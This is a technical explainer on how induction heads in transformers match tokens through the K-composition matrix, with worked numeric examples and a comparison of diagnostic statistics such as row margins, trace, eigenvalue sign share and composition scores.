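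This example uses the text "start A B C A", where "start" is a special token that occurs nowhere else and the last A is the destination. After division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, every diagonal entry is 6 and every other entry is 0. (With $d_{\text{head}} = 64$, each diagonal entry in M itself would be 48.) Every other term in the score is zero. The table compares a first head that attends only to the previous token with one that puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.3 on the current one.

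| Position | Token | Previous token | Score, exact head | Attention | Score, 0.7/0.3 head | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | none (attends to itself) | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.075 |
| 3 | B | A | 6 | 0.990 | 4.2 | 0.825 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 | 1.8 | 0.075 |

With the exact head, only B scores 6, so it receives $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or about 0.99, of the attention. With the less exact head, B's score falls to $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$. Each position that holds an A now also contains a weak record of A, which scores $0.3 \times 6 = 1.8$. Attention to B drops to about 0.83, and most of the difference goes to the two A's, one of which is the destination.

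Trained previous-token heads are imprecise in a similar way. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* reports the average attention of the TransformerLens model's previous-token head on random tokens. The current token and the token two back each received about 0.07, and most of the rest was split between the previous token and the start token. Position vectors alone would have put nearly all the attention on the previous token, and token embeddings alone would have put it on the start token. Attention to the start token weakens the real match but creates no false ones. If the first head puts half its attention there, at most half of the diagonal's advantage remains.

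A model may also have more than one previous-token head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) found three in the first layer of a small model, and each alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. With several such heads, the score contains a separate K-composition term for each, so a weak diagonal in one of the matrices doesn't mean the induction head fails to match.

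### How large the diagonal must be

A lead of 6 is plenty among five positions but not in a long text. If one source scores $m$ above each of the other $n-1$, it receives

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}$$

of the attention. In a context of 2,048 positions, a lead of 6 gives only about 0.16. Solving for $m$ gives the lead needed for a chosen share $p$, which is $m = \ln\left((n-1)\,p/(1-p)\right)$. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that this is also a general lower bound: whatever the other scores are, a source with share $p$ must exceed the lowest-scoring one by at least that much.

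| Context length | Lead for half the attention | Lead for 90% | Lead for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 2,048 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

The first head's imprecision raises these requirements. With the 0.7/0.3 split and A at only two positions besides the match, a diagonal of 6 gives B 3% of the attention over 2,048 positions. For B to get half, the diagonal would have to be about 10.9.

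The required lead grows with the logarithm of the context length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also derives. A trained M has a fixed largest entry, so no diagonal is large enough for every length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more broadly that, in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the attention on each item eventually falls below any chosen level as the input grows. Longer texts usually contain more matches, which limits the damage to induction. If A has appeared four times before in 2,048 positions, a diagonal of 6 puts about 44% of the attention on the four tokens that followed it.

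All four would receive equal shares, since they all use the entry $M[A,A]$. In trained heads, the shares can differ. Saanum (2025) gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* repeated seven times. In layer 15, one induction head attended most to the latest repetition, another attended most to the first, and a third attended to all of them about equally. The diagonal entry is the same for every repetition, so these differences must come from other parts of the score.

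The row margin, which is the diagonal entry minus the largest other entry in the row, is a useful guide to how sharply a head attends, but the number of close competing scores also matters. Suppose the match scores 8 in a context of 2,048 tokens. If one other source scores 6 and the rest score 0, the match receives 55% of the attention. With twenty sources at 6, it receives 23%, although the margin is still 2. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that, in general, how far scores must be scaled up before attention concentrates depends on how many competing scores lie within each distance of the maximum.

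### Why the text needs a start token

If we drop the start token and use "A B C A", the first A can attend only to itself, so it leaves a record of A at its own position. With the exact head, the first A and B both score 6, and each receives about half of the attention. The 0.7/0.3 head does worse because the first A still scores 6 but B scores only 4.2, so the induction head gives 85% of its attention to the first A and 14% to B.

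The look-back-two post tested this on the TransformerLens model. When the earlier "A B" came right after the start token, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 at the next A. When A was in the first position instead, the probability fell to about 0.000007. Even a false match that took most of the attention would not explain such a large drop. The post suggests that the model never learned to handle text without a start token.

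The start token also gives the head somewhere to attend when nothing matches. With M from the worked example, a current token that has not appeared before would score 0 against every position, and the head would copy a blend of the whole text. Elhage and colleagues note that heads often use certain tokens as a resting position, and that these tokens have small value vectors, so the head copies little. M alone can't create this preference if the first head is exact, because the token right after the start also holds a record of the start token and would score just as highly. Some other term has to favour the first position. If that term added 4 to the first position's score in the five-position example, an unmatched token would send 93% of its attention there, and a matched A would still send 88% to B.

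### Why only entries in the same row compete

Adding the same number to every entry in a row of M leaves the attention unchanged, because the first head's weights sum to 1 and every source's score therefore rises equally. A row with 26 on the diagonal and 20 elsewhere produces the same attention as one with 6 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. In the five-position text, both put 99% of the attention on the match. A row with 20 on the diagonal and 19 elsewhere puts only 40% there, even though its diagonal entry is much larger than 6. The diagonal entry can even be negative, provided the other entries in the row are lower.

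A diagonal entry therefore counts as "large" when it is large compared with the rest of its row. Ranking tokens by their diagonal entries, or colouring the whole matrix on one scale, mixes real differences in matching with row constants that have no effect. Margins are safer to compare across rows because the constants cancel, although layer normalisation can still scale the margins differently at each destination.

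Adding 5 to every entry in C's column, by contrast, makes the head more likely to attend to tokens that follow C, regardless of the current token. This also raises $M[C,C]$, but it is a general preference for tokens that follow C, not a match with the current token.

### What large off-diagonal entries mean

Some large off-diagonal entries look like sensible approximate matches. A leading space or a capital letter often turns the same word into a different token, so " cat" and "Cat" have separate rows and columns. Suppose $M[\text{" cat"}, \text{"Cat"}]$ is 4 and the diagonal entry is 6. If the text contains both "Cat sat" and "the cat ran", the induction head at a later " cat" attends about 7.4 times as strongly to "ran" as to "sat". If the text contains only "Cat sat", "sat" still receives 93% of the attention among five positions, but it would receive too little to matter in a context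 of 2,048. The reverse entry, $M[\text{"Cat"}, \text{" cat"}]$, can be quite different because one token supplies the query and the other the record.

Matching similar tokens doesn't always help an induction head. Elhage and colleagues point out that a less common name may be a single token after a space (" Ralph") but two tokens without one ("R" and "alph"). A large entry for "R" and " Ralph" would make the induction head attend to the word after " Ralph", perhaps "said", when the right continuation is "alph". To predict "alph", a head should attend to " Ralph" itself, as some heads in their one-layer models do.

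Other off-diagonal entries may just reflect the low rank of M. An entry's size does not distinguish a useful near match from an accident, so one has to look at which tokens are involved and whether text that followed one would be a good guess after the other.

### Matching and copying

A dominant diagonal in M concerns where the induction head attends. Whether the head then predicts the token it finds depends on a different matrix,

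$$W_U\, W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, W_E ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. In "A B ... A", matching relies on $M[A,A]$, while copying relies on the diagonal entry for B in this second matrix. Elhage and colleagues call M the QK version of a "copying matrix", which is a fair analogy, but a head can have either property without the other. The previous-token head's own copying belongs to the matching side, since its purpose here is to supply the key.

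*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) analyses a model that outputs the largest token in a sequence by copying without matching. Its OV circuit has large positive diagonal entries, and each is the largest in its row for all but about the seven smallest tokens. Its QK circuit gives higher attention scores to larger tokens rather than to tokens that equal the current one. A strong diagonal in the OV circuit alone would therefore be poor evidence of an induction head.

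Singh and colleagues studied the query-key match and copying separately during training. Their model saw two images with random labels and then had to label a third image from one of the same two classes. They held some of the computations at their correct values throughout training and watched the model learn the rest. Adding image classes slowed learning of the match but not of copying. When there were more possible labels, copying took much longer to learn, but the match did not.

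## How is the strength of the diagonal measured?

M has one row for each of about 50,000 tokens, and attention depends on how the entries within a row compare. Researchers summarise these comparisons with a few statistics. Some are calculated for each row separately and others for the matrix as a whole, and for some matrices the two kinds give completely different results.

### Top-1 fraction, top-k fraction and median rank

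For each token $a$, count the entries in its row that are at least as large as the diagonal entry, including the diagonal entry itself:

$$r_a = \#\{\, b : M[a,b] \ge M[a,a] \,\} .$$

For each token $a$, $r_a$ is the rank of the diagonal entry within its row, where rank 1 means that it is the largest entry. The diagonal top-1 fraction is the share of tokens with $r_a = 1$, and the top-k fraction is the share with $r_a \le k$. The median rank is the median of $r_a$ over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a random matrix would have a top-1 fraction of about 1 in 50,000 and a median rank of about 25,000, so even a modest top-1 fraction can be far above chance. For example, Catruna and Radoi report a top-1 fraction of about one in five for the copying matrix of an induction head.

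The top-1 fraction tests the row condition directly. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) uses a version called the token matching ratio. As printed, its formula compares token $j$ only with tokens numbered $j$ or lower, which makes the test easier to pass. With the paper's vocabulary of 64 tokens, a random matrix would score about 7%, compared with 1.6% if the formula included every token in each comparison.

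The top-k fraction allows for near duplicates, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. Elhage and colleagues suggest it for copying matrices because these variants may reasonably score as high as the word itself.

The median rank shows how close a typical token's diagonal entry is to the top of its row, even when it isn't the largest. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses ranks to study a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. The query side of its matrix holds each token's unembedding, and the key side holds the token's embedding after the first MLP layer. GPT-2 Small embeds and unembeds with the same weights, so a head that only matches similar vectors could also produce high ranks. To check this, the paper used the key-side vectors on both sides, and the diagonal entries were much further from the top of their rows. A similar control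 for M would replace the previous-token head's OV matrix with that of another first-layer head. If the diagonal is equally strong, the match does not depend on the previous-token head in particular.

The median rank can be good even when the head fails on most text. Suppose that, after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the columns for "the" and the comma contain 7 throughout, every other diagonal entry is 6 and everything else is 0. The median rank is 3 out of 50,000 and the top-3 fraction is 100%. But most English texts contain both "the" and a comma, and the head would attend more to the tokens after them than to the token after the real match. The top-1 fraction, which is almost 0, correctly indicates this failure. However, if the two columns belonged to tokens that never occur in real text, the top-1 fraction would still be almost 0 even though the head would match correctly.

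All three statistics also count every token once, however common it is. The 1,000 most common tokens are 2% of a vocabulary of 50,000, so the top-1 fraction can be 98% even if none of them has its largest entry on the diagonal. Weighting tokens by their frequency in text avoids this problem.

### The row margin, and why 64 dimensions can be enough

The row margin measures how far ahead the diagonal entry is:

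$$m_a = M[a,a] - \max_{b \ne a} M[a,b] .$$

It is positive exactly when $r_a = 1$. After division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, it is in the same units as attention scores.

A simple example shows why the top-1 fraction is not enough without the margin. Place $n$ tokens evenly around a circle of radius 1, and use each token's point as both its query and its record. Then

$$M[a,b] = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (a-b)}{n}\right) .$$

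This matrix has rank 2, because each point has only two coordinates. Every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is smaller, so the top-1 fraction is 100% for any number of tokens. But the margin is $1 - \cos(2\pi/n)$, which is roughly $2\pi^2/n^2$. For 50,000 tokens, that is about 0.000000008.

Such a margin is useless in practice. Suppose we scale the matrix up until each match scores 20 after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. In a text of 2,048 different tokens chosen at random, the matching token would still receive only about 0.5% of the attention, because so many other tokens lie close to it on the circle.

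A low rank therefore limits the margin much more than the top-1 fraction. Only rank 1 tightly limits the fraction. Every entry of a rank-1 matrix is a product $q_a k_b$, so the largest entry in a row is in the column with either the largest or the smallest $k_b$. At most two tokens can then have their diagonal entry as the largest in their row.

Tokens have more room between them in 64 dimensions. If each token has a random direction, the cosines between different tokens are typically around 0.125 in size. Even the closest of the 49,999 other tokens usually has a cosine of only about 0.5, so the margin is about half the diagonal entry. If a match scores 20 in the same random text, the head would put over 99.9% of its attention on it. A rank-64 matrix can therefore match 50,000 tokens quite well.

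Training can't remove the interference altogether. In any matrix of rank $r$, the sum of the squared entries is at least $1/r$ times the square of the diagonal's sum. If every diagonal entry is 1 and the rank is 64, the off-diagonal entries must have a root-mean-square size of at least about $1/8$. Random directions already come close to this limit, so training can't reduce the average interference much. It could still shift the largest interference to pairs of tokens that rarely appear together.

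*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) tested low-rank matching in a trained head that compares whole vectors instead of tokens. The head's QK matrix resembled the identity when plotted, but its rank was too low to be exactly the identity. The paper therefore replaced the matrix with a low-rank approximation of the identity, and took the result as strong evidence that the head works this way. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) finds that the capacity of a single attention layer depends more on the dimension of its heads' values than on the dimension of their queries and keys. This suggests that picking out the right source may need fewer dimensions than carrying its content.

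The margin can also mislead, because the closest competitor in the vocabulary may never appear in the same text as the match. For example, " cat" and "Cat" could have a tiny margin that does no harm. Drawing the competitors from real text can help. In the example with random directions, the closest of 2,047 random tokens has a cosine of about 0.41 instead of 0.5. Margins also vary from token to token, so the median and a low percentile together are more informative than an average.

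### The trace

The trace of M is the sum of its diagonal entries, and calculating it from the factored form $M = Q^\top K$ takes little compute.

The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$ for some nonzero vector $v$. To see why, start with two matrices whose product is square in either order:

$$\operatorname{tr}(AB) = \sum_i \sum_k A_{ik} B_{ki} = \sum_k \sum_i B_{ki} A_{ik} = \operatorname{tr}(BA) .$$

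If we allow complex numbers, we can write any square matrix as $M = P T P^{-1}$, where $T$ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal and zeros below it. Then

$$\sum_a M[a,a] = \operatorname{tr}(P \cdot T P^{-1}) = \operatorname{tr}(T P^{-1} \cdot P) = \operatorname{tr}(T) = \sum_i \lambda_i .$$

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the sum is real.

Dividing the trace by the number of tokens gives the average diagonal entry, but a few tokens with very large entries can dominate that average. The trace also excludes the rest of each row. For example, adding 5 to every entry of M raises the trace by 250,000 without changing the attention.

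Olsson and colleagues used the trace to track matching during training, in models with many candidate previous-token heads. For a given later head, they computed M with every earlier head and weighted each matrix by that earlier head's average attention to the previous position on an example text. They summed the weighted matrices and took the trace. In small attention-only models, the result correlated well with a behavioural score. To compute that score, they repeated a random sequence of 25 tokens four times and measured how much attention the head gave to the tokens that induction would pick out.

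The curves from Olsson and colleagues also show that the trace depends on the overall size of the weights. Partway through training, they reduced the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and the curves bend visibly at that point. The bend comes well after the induction heads formed, and Olsson and colleagues treat it as unrelated to their formation.

### The share of positive eigenvalues

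Dividing by the total size of the eigenvalues removes the overall scale:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} .$$

This statistic is 1 if every nonzero eigenvalue is positive, $-1$ if every one is negative, and 0 if they cancel out. It differs from the share of eigenvalues that are positive. If 90% were positive, 10% were negative and all had the same size, it would be 0.8. Elhage and colleagues use it as their working test for both matching and copying. They expect a random matrix to have as many positive as negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones, so a value near 1 is unlikely to arise by chance.

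The calculation needs only the 64 × 64 matrix $KQ^\top$, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as M. At least 49,936 of M's eigenvalues are zero, and these add nothing to either sum. For the circle of 50,000 tokens, $KQ^\top$ is a 2 × 2 matrix with 25,000 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere. Both eigenvalues are 25,000, so the statistic is 1, its maximum, even though the margin is negligible.

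An eigenvector gives a weight to every token, so a positive eigenvalue can come from matching groups of tokens instead of individual tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is singular and half is plural, and M contains 1 where two tokens are both singular or both plural and $-1$ where they differ. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 50,000. The trace and the eigenvalue statistic are the same as for the circle, but "cats" matches "dogs" as well as it matches "cats". Elhage and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense in much this way.

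Individual tokens can also fail when all the eigenvalues are positive. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrix with rows $(4,-3)$ and $(2,-1)$ has eigenvalues 1 and 2, the solutions of $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$. Both are positive, but the second token's diagonal entry is $-1$, and that token gives a score of 2 to a record of the other token. The diagonal entry can be negative because the eigenvectors, $(1,1)$ and $(3,2)$, are only about 11 degrees apart. If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, positive eigenvalues would rule out a negative diagonal entry, but the diagonal entry still might not be the largest in its row. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,5)$ has perpendicular eigenvectors and positive eigenvalues of about 5.83 and 0.17, but the largest entry in its first row is the off-diagonal 2.

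Adding constants that don't affect attention can also inflate the statistic. The matrix with rows $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ matches each of two tokens to the other. Its eigenvalues are 1 and $-1$, so the statistic is 0. Adding 10 to every entry leaves the attention unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 21 and $-1$, and the statistic rises to 0.91.

We can avoid this by subtracting the average column of $K$ from every column before computing anything. Each row of M then averages zero, and the margins and ranks stay the same. In the last example, the eigenvalues become 0 and $-1$, and the statistic falls to $-1$, which better describes a matrix that never matches a token with itself. This correction does not help with the matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2, where the statistic stays at 1.

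| Matrix | Top-1 fraction | Row margins | Trace | Eigenvalue statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens on a circle | 100% | 0.000000008 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Singular and plural groups | 0% | 0 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) | 50% | 7 and −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rows (10, 11) and (11, 10) | 0% | −1 and −1 | 20 | 0.91 |

Elhage and colleagues recognize that positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying or matching. They call such eigenvalues "quite strong evidence" because they agreed with manual inspection and with the other measures they tried. Olsson and colleagues later found that the same statistic correlated well with a behavioural test of copying in small attention-only models. For matching, their comparison used the weighted trace. There is little reason to rely on eigenvalues alone, since the top-1 fraction and the margins take only seconds to compute for the whole vocabulary.

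### What the K-composition score measures

The K-composition score is a different kind of measure. It leaves out the embeddings and compares the sizes of three matrices:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The score is high when the previous-token head writes mainly into directions that the induction head's keys read strongly. It measures how much one head reads from the other, and a head can read a record without matching equal tokens.

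An example with two tokens shows the difference. Let their embeddings be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and let the induction head's QK matrix be the identity, so that M equals the previous-token head's OV matrix.

| OV matrix, by rows | Effect | K-composition score | Top-1 fraction | Eigenvalue statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | Each token matches itself | 0.71 | 100% | 1 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −1) | Each token avoids itself | 0.71 | 0% | −1 |
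| (0, 1), (1, 0) | Each token matches the other | 0.71 | 0% | 0 |

Elhage and colleagues made the same distinction when they considered whether their argument was circular. They had selected the induction heads for their high K-composition, then tested a matrix built from that same composition. But a high K-composition score gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, so finding them was separate evidence.

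The score lies between 0 and 1, but it can be small even when two heads align well. For two heads with 64 dimensions each in a 768-dimensional residual stream, a random alignment gives about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If both heads used the same 64 directions with equal strength, the score would be only 0.125. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape, and most pairs of heads in their model score below that average.

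*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* criticises the composition score because a few strong directions can dominate it. Standard preprocessing of the weights also changes the score substantially, even though it leaves the model's output the same. The paper's own measure of subspace overlap does not depend on the strength of each direction. In a two-layer TransformerLens model, it identified both top previous-token heads as partners of the strongest induction head, while the composition score identified only one.

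Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the composition score too noisy to be useful in GPT-2 Small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Splitting each head's matrix into rank-1 pieces helped with query and value composition, where one or two pieces stood out, but no piece stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because a rank-1 matrix can make the diagonal entry the largest in its row for at most two tokens, so matching every token in the vocabulary to itself requires many pieces.

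Song and colleagues use two further measures that don't use embeddings. Their subspace matching score takes the ten strongest directions that the first head writes and the ten strongest that the second head's keys read, and finds the best alignment between them, so a single shared direction is enough for a perfect score. Their diagonal score, which is closer to a test of matching, takes the average diagonal entry of $W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, subtracts the average of all entries and divides by their standard deviation.

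If the average entry of this matrix is close to zero, the diagonal score is nearly equal to the trace divided by the Frobenius norm. Rotating the residual stream changes neither the trace nor the norm, so the score is not arbitrary even though individual entries have no fixed meaning. It can also be negative, unlike the K-composition score. Its main weakness is that it weights every direction in the residual stream equally. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large $d_{\text{model}}$, token embeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. A strong diagonal could therefore come partly from directions in which the embeddings have only small components.

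### The correction to the 2021 composition diagram

The original composition diagram by Elhage and colleagues did not show the composition scores they had defined, because their software multiplied the matrices in reverse order. According to the correction, the programmer may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values, whose squares sum to the squared Frobenius norm.

For K-composition, the intended numerator was

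$$\lVert (W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top W_K^{\text{ind}}\, W_O^{\text{prev}}\, W_V^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F ,$$

but the library computed one of

$$\lVert W_K^{\text{ind}}\, W_O^{\text{prev}}\, W_V^{\text{prev}}\, (W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top \rVert_F \quad \text{or} \quad \lVert W_V^{\text{prev}}\, (W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top W_K^{\text{ind}}\, W_O^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F .$$

The factors are in the same cyclic order each time, so all three products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Their norms can be very different. For example, take

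$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Both products have eigenvalues 1 and 0, but the norm of $AB$ is 1 and the norm of $BA$ is about 10.05. If $B$ writes and $A$ reads, the correct composition score is about 0.10, because $B$ writes only in the first direction and $A$ reads mainly from the second. The reversed product would give a score of 1.

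The mistaken score was still related to induction, because both reordered products contain $W_V^{\text{prev}} (W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top$. This factor is large when the previous-token head's values and the induction head's queries read similar directions. An induction head needs this overlap, because its query comes from the current token and must match a record of the same token. The score therefore responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. The first reordered product is the matrix $KQ^\top$ without the embeddings in the middle. Its norm limits how large the eigenvalues can be but does not indicate their sign.

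The error affected only this diagram, which originally appeared to show significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, so the matrix M built from the previous-token head describes only part of what they compare.

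## Which other token terms enter the same score, and how are they separated?

M accounts for only one term in the induction head's score. With eight first-layer heads, the residual stream has nine pieces (the embedding and eight head outputs) at both the destination and the source, so the score is a sum of 81 terms. With twelve heads, the sum has 169 terms.

### The full expansion

Multiplying out both sides, as Elhage and colleagues do in tensor notation, gives five families of terms:

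$$
\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = {} & D[t_i, t_j] \;+\; \sum_{m \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jm}\, M[t_i, t_m] \;+\; \sum_{h \ne \text{prev}} \sum_{m \le j} A^h_{jm}\, M_h[t_i, t_m] \\
& + \sum_{g} \sum_{p \le i} A^g_{ip}\, N_g[t_p, t_j] \;+\; \sum_{g,h} \sum_{p \le i} \sum_{m \le j} A^g_{ip}\, A^h_{jm}\, R_{gh}[t_p, t_m] .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $g$ and $h$ run over first-layer heads, and the new matrices are

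$$
\begin{aligned}
D &= W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_E, & M_h &= W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^h W_E, \\
N_g &= W_E^\top (W_{OV}^g)^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_E, & R_{gh} &= W_E^\top (W_{OV}^g)^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^h W_E .
\end{aligned}
$$

D, the direct-path matrix, compares the current token with the source token without involving any first-layer head. $M_h$ is the same product as M with another first-layer head $h$ in place of the previous-token head, so it compares the current token with what head $h$ brought to the source. $N_g$ belongs to Q-composition and compares tokens that head $g$ brought to the destination with the source token. $R_{gh}$ compares what head $g$ brought to the destination with what head $h$ brought to the source, where $g$ and $h$ can be the same head. With eight first-layer heads, there is one D term, one M term, seven $M_h$ terms, eight $N_g$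 terms and 64 $R_{gh}$ terms.

All of these matrices can have a dominant diagonal, but a match means something different in each. The table shows which source a match would favour at the end of "X A B C ... X A", if each first-layer head attended to exactly one position.

| Term | Token on the query side | Token on the key side | Source favoured by a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Current | Source | Earlier A, and the current position |
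| M | Current | One before the source | B |
| $M_h$, head looks two back | Current | Two before the source | C |
| $N_g$, head looks one back | One before the current | Source | Both X's |
| $R_{gh}$, both look one back | One before the current | One before the source | Earlier A, and the current position |
| $R_{gh}$, $g$ looks one back, $h$ two | One before the current | Two before the source | B |

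A match leads to B only if the key side reads from exactly one position further back than the query side. M is the simplest term of this kind. The term in the last row helps the head match two consecutive tokens instead of one. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends further back, presumably for this purpose.

Real heads can match more than one row. From position vectors alone, the second first-layer head in *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* would put about 0.59 of its attention two tokens back and 0.28 one token back. Its K-composition term therefore mixes comparisons with both tokens, and a dominant diagonal in its $M_h$ would favour C and, less strongly, B.

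### How the direct path competes with the match

With $Q = W_Q^{\text{ind}} W_E$ as before, $M = Q^\top K$ and $D = Q^\top (W_K^{\text{ind}} W_E)$. Both matrices compare the current token's query with keys in the same 64 dimensions, but D's keys come from the source token and M's come from the record of its predecessor. If the previous-token head wrote an exact copy of each embedding, the two matrices would be identical and the induction head would score A and a record of A equally. In the hand-built weights of Bietti and colleagues, D is close to zero because each record is nearly orthogonal to the embeddings.

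Take the text "start A B C A" again, with an exact previous-token head, 6 on M's diagonal and 0 elsewhere, all after division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Suppose D has $d$ on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. B still scores 6, but the first A and the current A now score $d$ each, so B receives

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 2e^d + 2}$$

of the attention. With $d = 4$, this is about 0.78, and most of the rest goes to the two A's. With $d = -2$, it is slightly above 0.99.

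Competition from D is much more damaging when the previous-token head is imprecise, because the imprecision weakens the match but not D. The second column below uses the first head from the earlier example, which puts 0.7 of its attention on the previous token and 0.3 on the current one.

| Diagonal of D | Attention to B, exact head | Attention to B, 0.7/0.3 head |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
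| 0 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| −2 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With the less exact head, each A scores 1.8 because it holds a weak record of itself. A diagonal of 4 in D raises this to 5.8, above B's 4.2. A diagonal of −2 cancels the false match almost exactly, so a somewhat negative diagonal in D would help a trained induction head.

D and M add up when a token occurs twice in a row. In "start A A B C A", the second A and B both hold a record of A, so with an exact head and without D they receive equal attention. If D's diagonal is 4, the second A scores 10 and receives 98% of the attention. If the diagonal is −2, B receives 88%.

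A large off-diagonal entry $D[A,B]$ increases attention to B whenever A is the current token, whether or not B followed A earlier in the text. Many heads in one-layer models attend this way to plausible continuations of A. If a whole column of D is high, the head attends more to that source token regardless of the current one. Neither pattern appears on D's diagonal, so a small diagonal doesn't make the direct path negligible.

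### Splitting the score on real text

The matrices cover every possible pair of tokens, but the size of each term on actual text also depends on the first-layer attention patterns. To measure it, we can run the model once and save the embedding and each first-layer head's output at every position. Call these pieces $u^0_i, u^1_i, \ldots$, with $u^0_i$ the embedding. Their sum is $x_i$. Passing each piece through the induction head's query and key weights gives the contribution of every pair:

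$$c^{ab}_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q^{\text{ind}} u^a_i)^\top (W_K^{\text{ind}} u^b_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

With eight heads and a text of 512 tokens, this produces 81 tables of 512 × 512 numbers, or about 85 MB. The tables should add up to the model's own scores, up to rounding error. Any larger difference means something is missing, such as a bias or a position vector.

To include the bias terms, Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, append a 1 to every residual-stream vector, so that one slightly larger matrix produces the whole score. In the table of pairs, the query bias becomes one more piece on the query side. For layer normalisation, we can apply the linear steps to each piece separately and divide by the standard deviation recorded for the full residual stream. If the model adds position vectors to queries and keys, we treat those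 vectors as separate pieces.

The next step is to subtract each query's mean over the sources it can attend to. With positions numbered from 1,

$$\tilde c^{ab}_{ij} = c^{ab}_{ij} - \frac{1}{i} \sum_{k \le i} c^{ab}_{ik} .$$

Subtracting each term's mean over the sources leaves the attention unchanged. Without this step, a term that added 20 to every source's score would look more important than one that added 6 to the matching source's score alone. The mean must exclude masked sources because the head can't attend to them.

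### Ranking by spread or by covariance

A simple way to rank the terms is by their standard deviation over sources. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses this measure because only the spread of scores for a given query can affect attention. The paper splits one side at a time, so each piece of the key is scored against the complete query. With eight first-layer heads, this gives 9 terms instead of 81, but combines the M term with every $R_{gh}$ term that has the previous-token head on the key side.

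Standard deviations do not add up to the standard deviation of the total, and terms that cancel can both rank highly. Covariance with the total score avoids the first problem. If $\tilde s_{ij}$ is the centred total for one query, and $r$ runs over all the terms, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s) = \operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_r \tilde c^{\,r},\, \tilde s\Big) = \sum_r \operatorname{Cov}(\tilde c^{\,r}, \tilde s) .$$

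Dividing each term's covariance with the total score by the variance of the total gives that term's share. The shares sum to 1 even if the terms are correlated, and a term has a negative share if its covariance with the total is negative. For a whole text, one can add up the covariances over all queries before dividing, although later queries then count for more if each source has equal weight.

Neither measure shows whether a term helps induction. The table uses "start A B C A" and the exact head again, and adds a more direct measure, the term's contribution to B minus its average contribution to the other four sources.

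| Diagonal of D | Term | Standard deviation | Covariance share | B minus the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | M | 2.40 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 4 | D | 1.96 | 0.33 | −2 |
| −2 | M | 2.40 | 0.78 | 6 |
| −2 | D | 0.98 | 0.22 | 1 |

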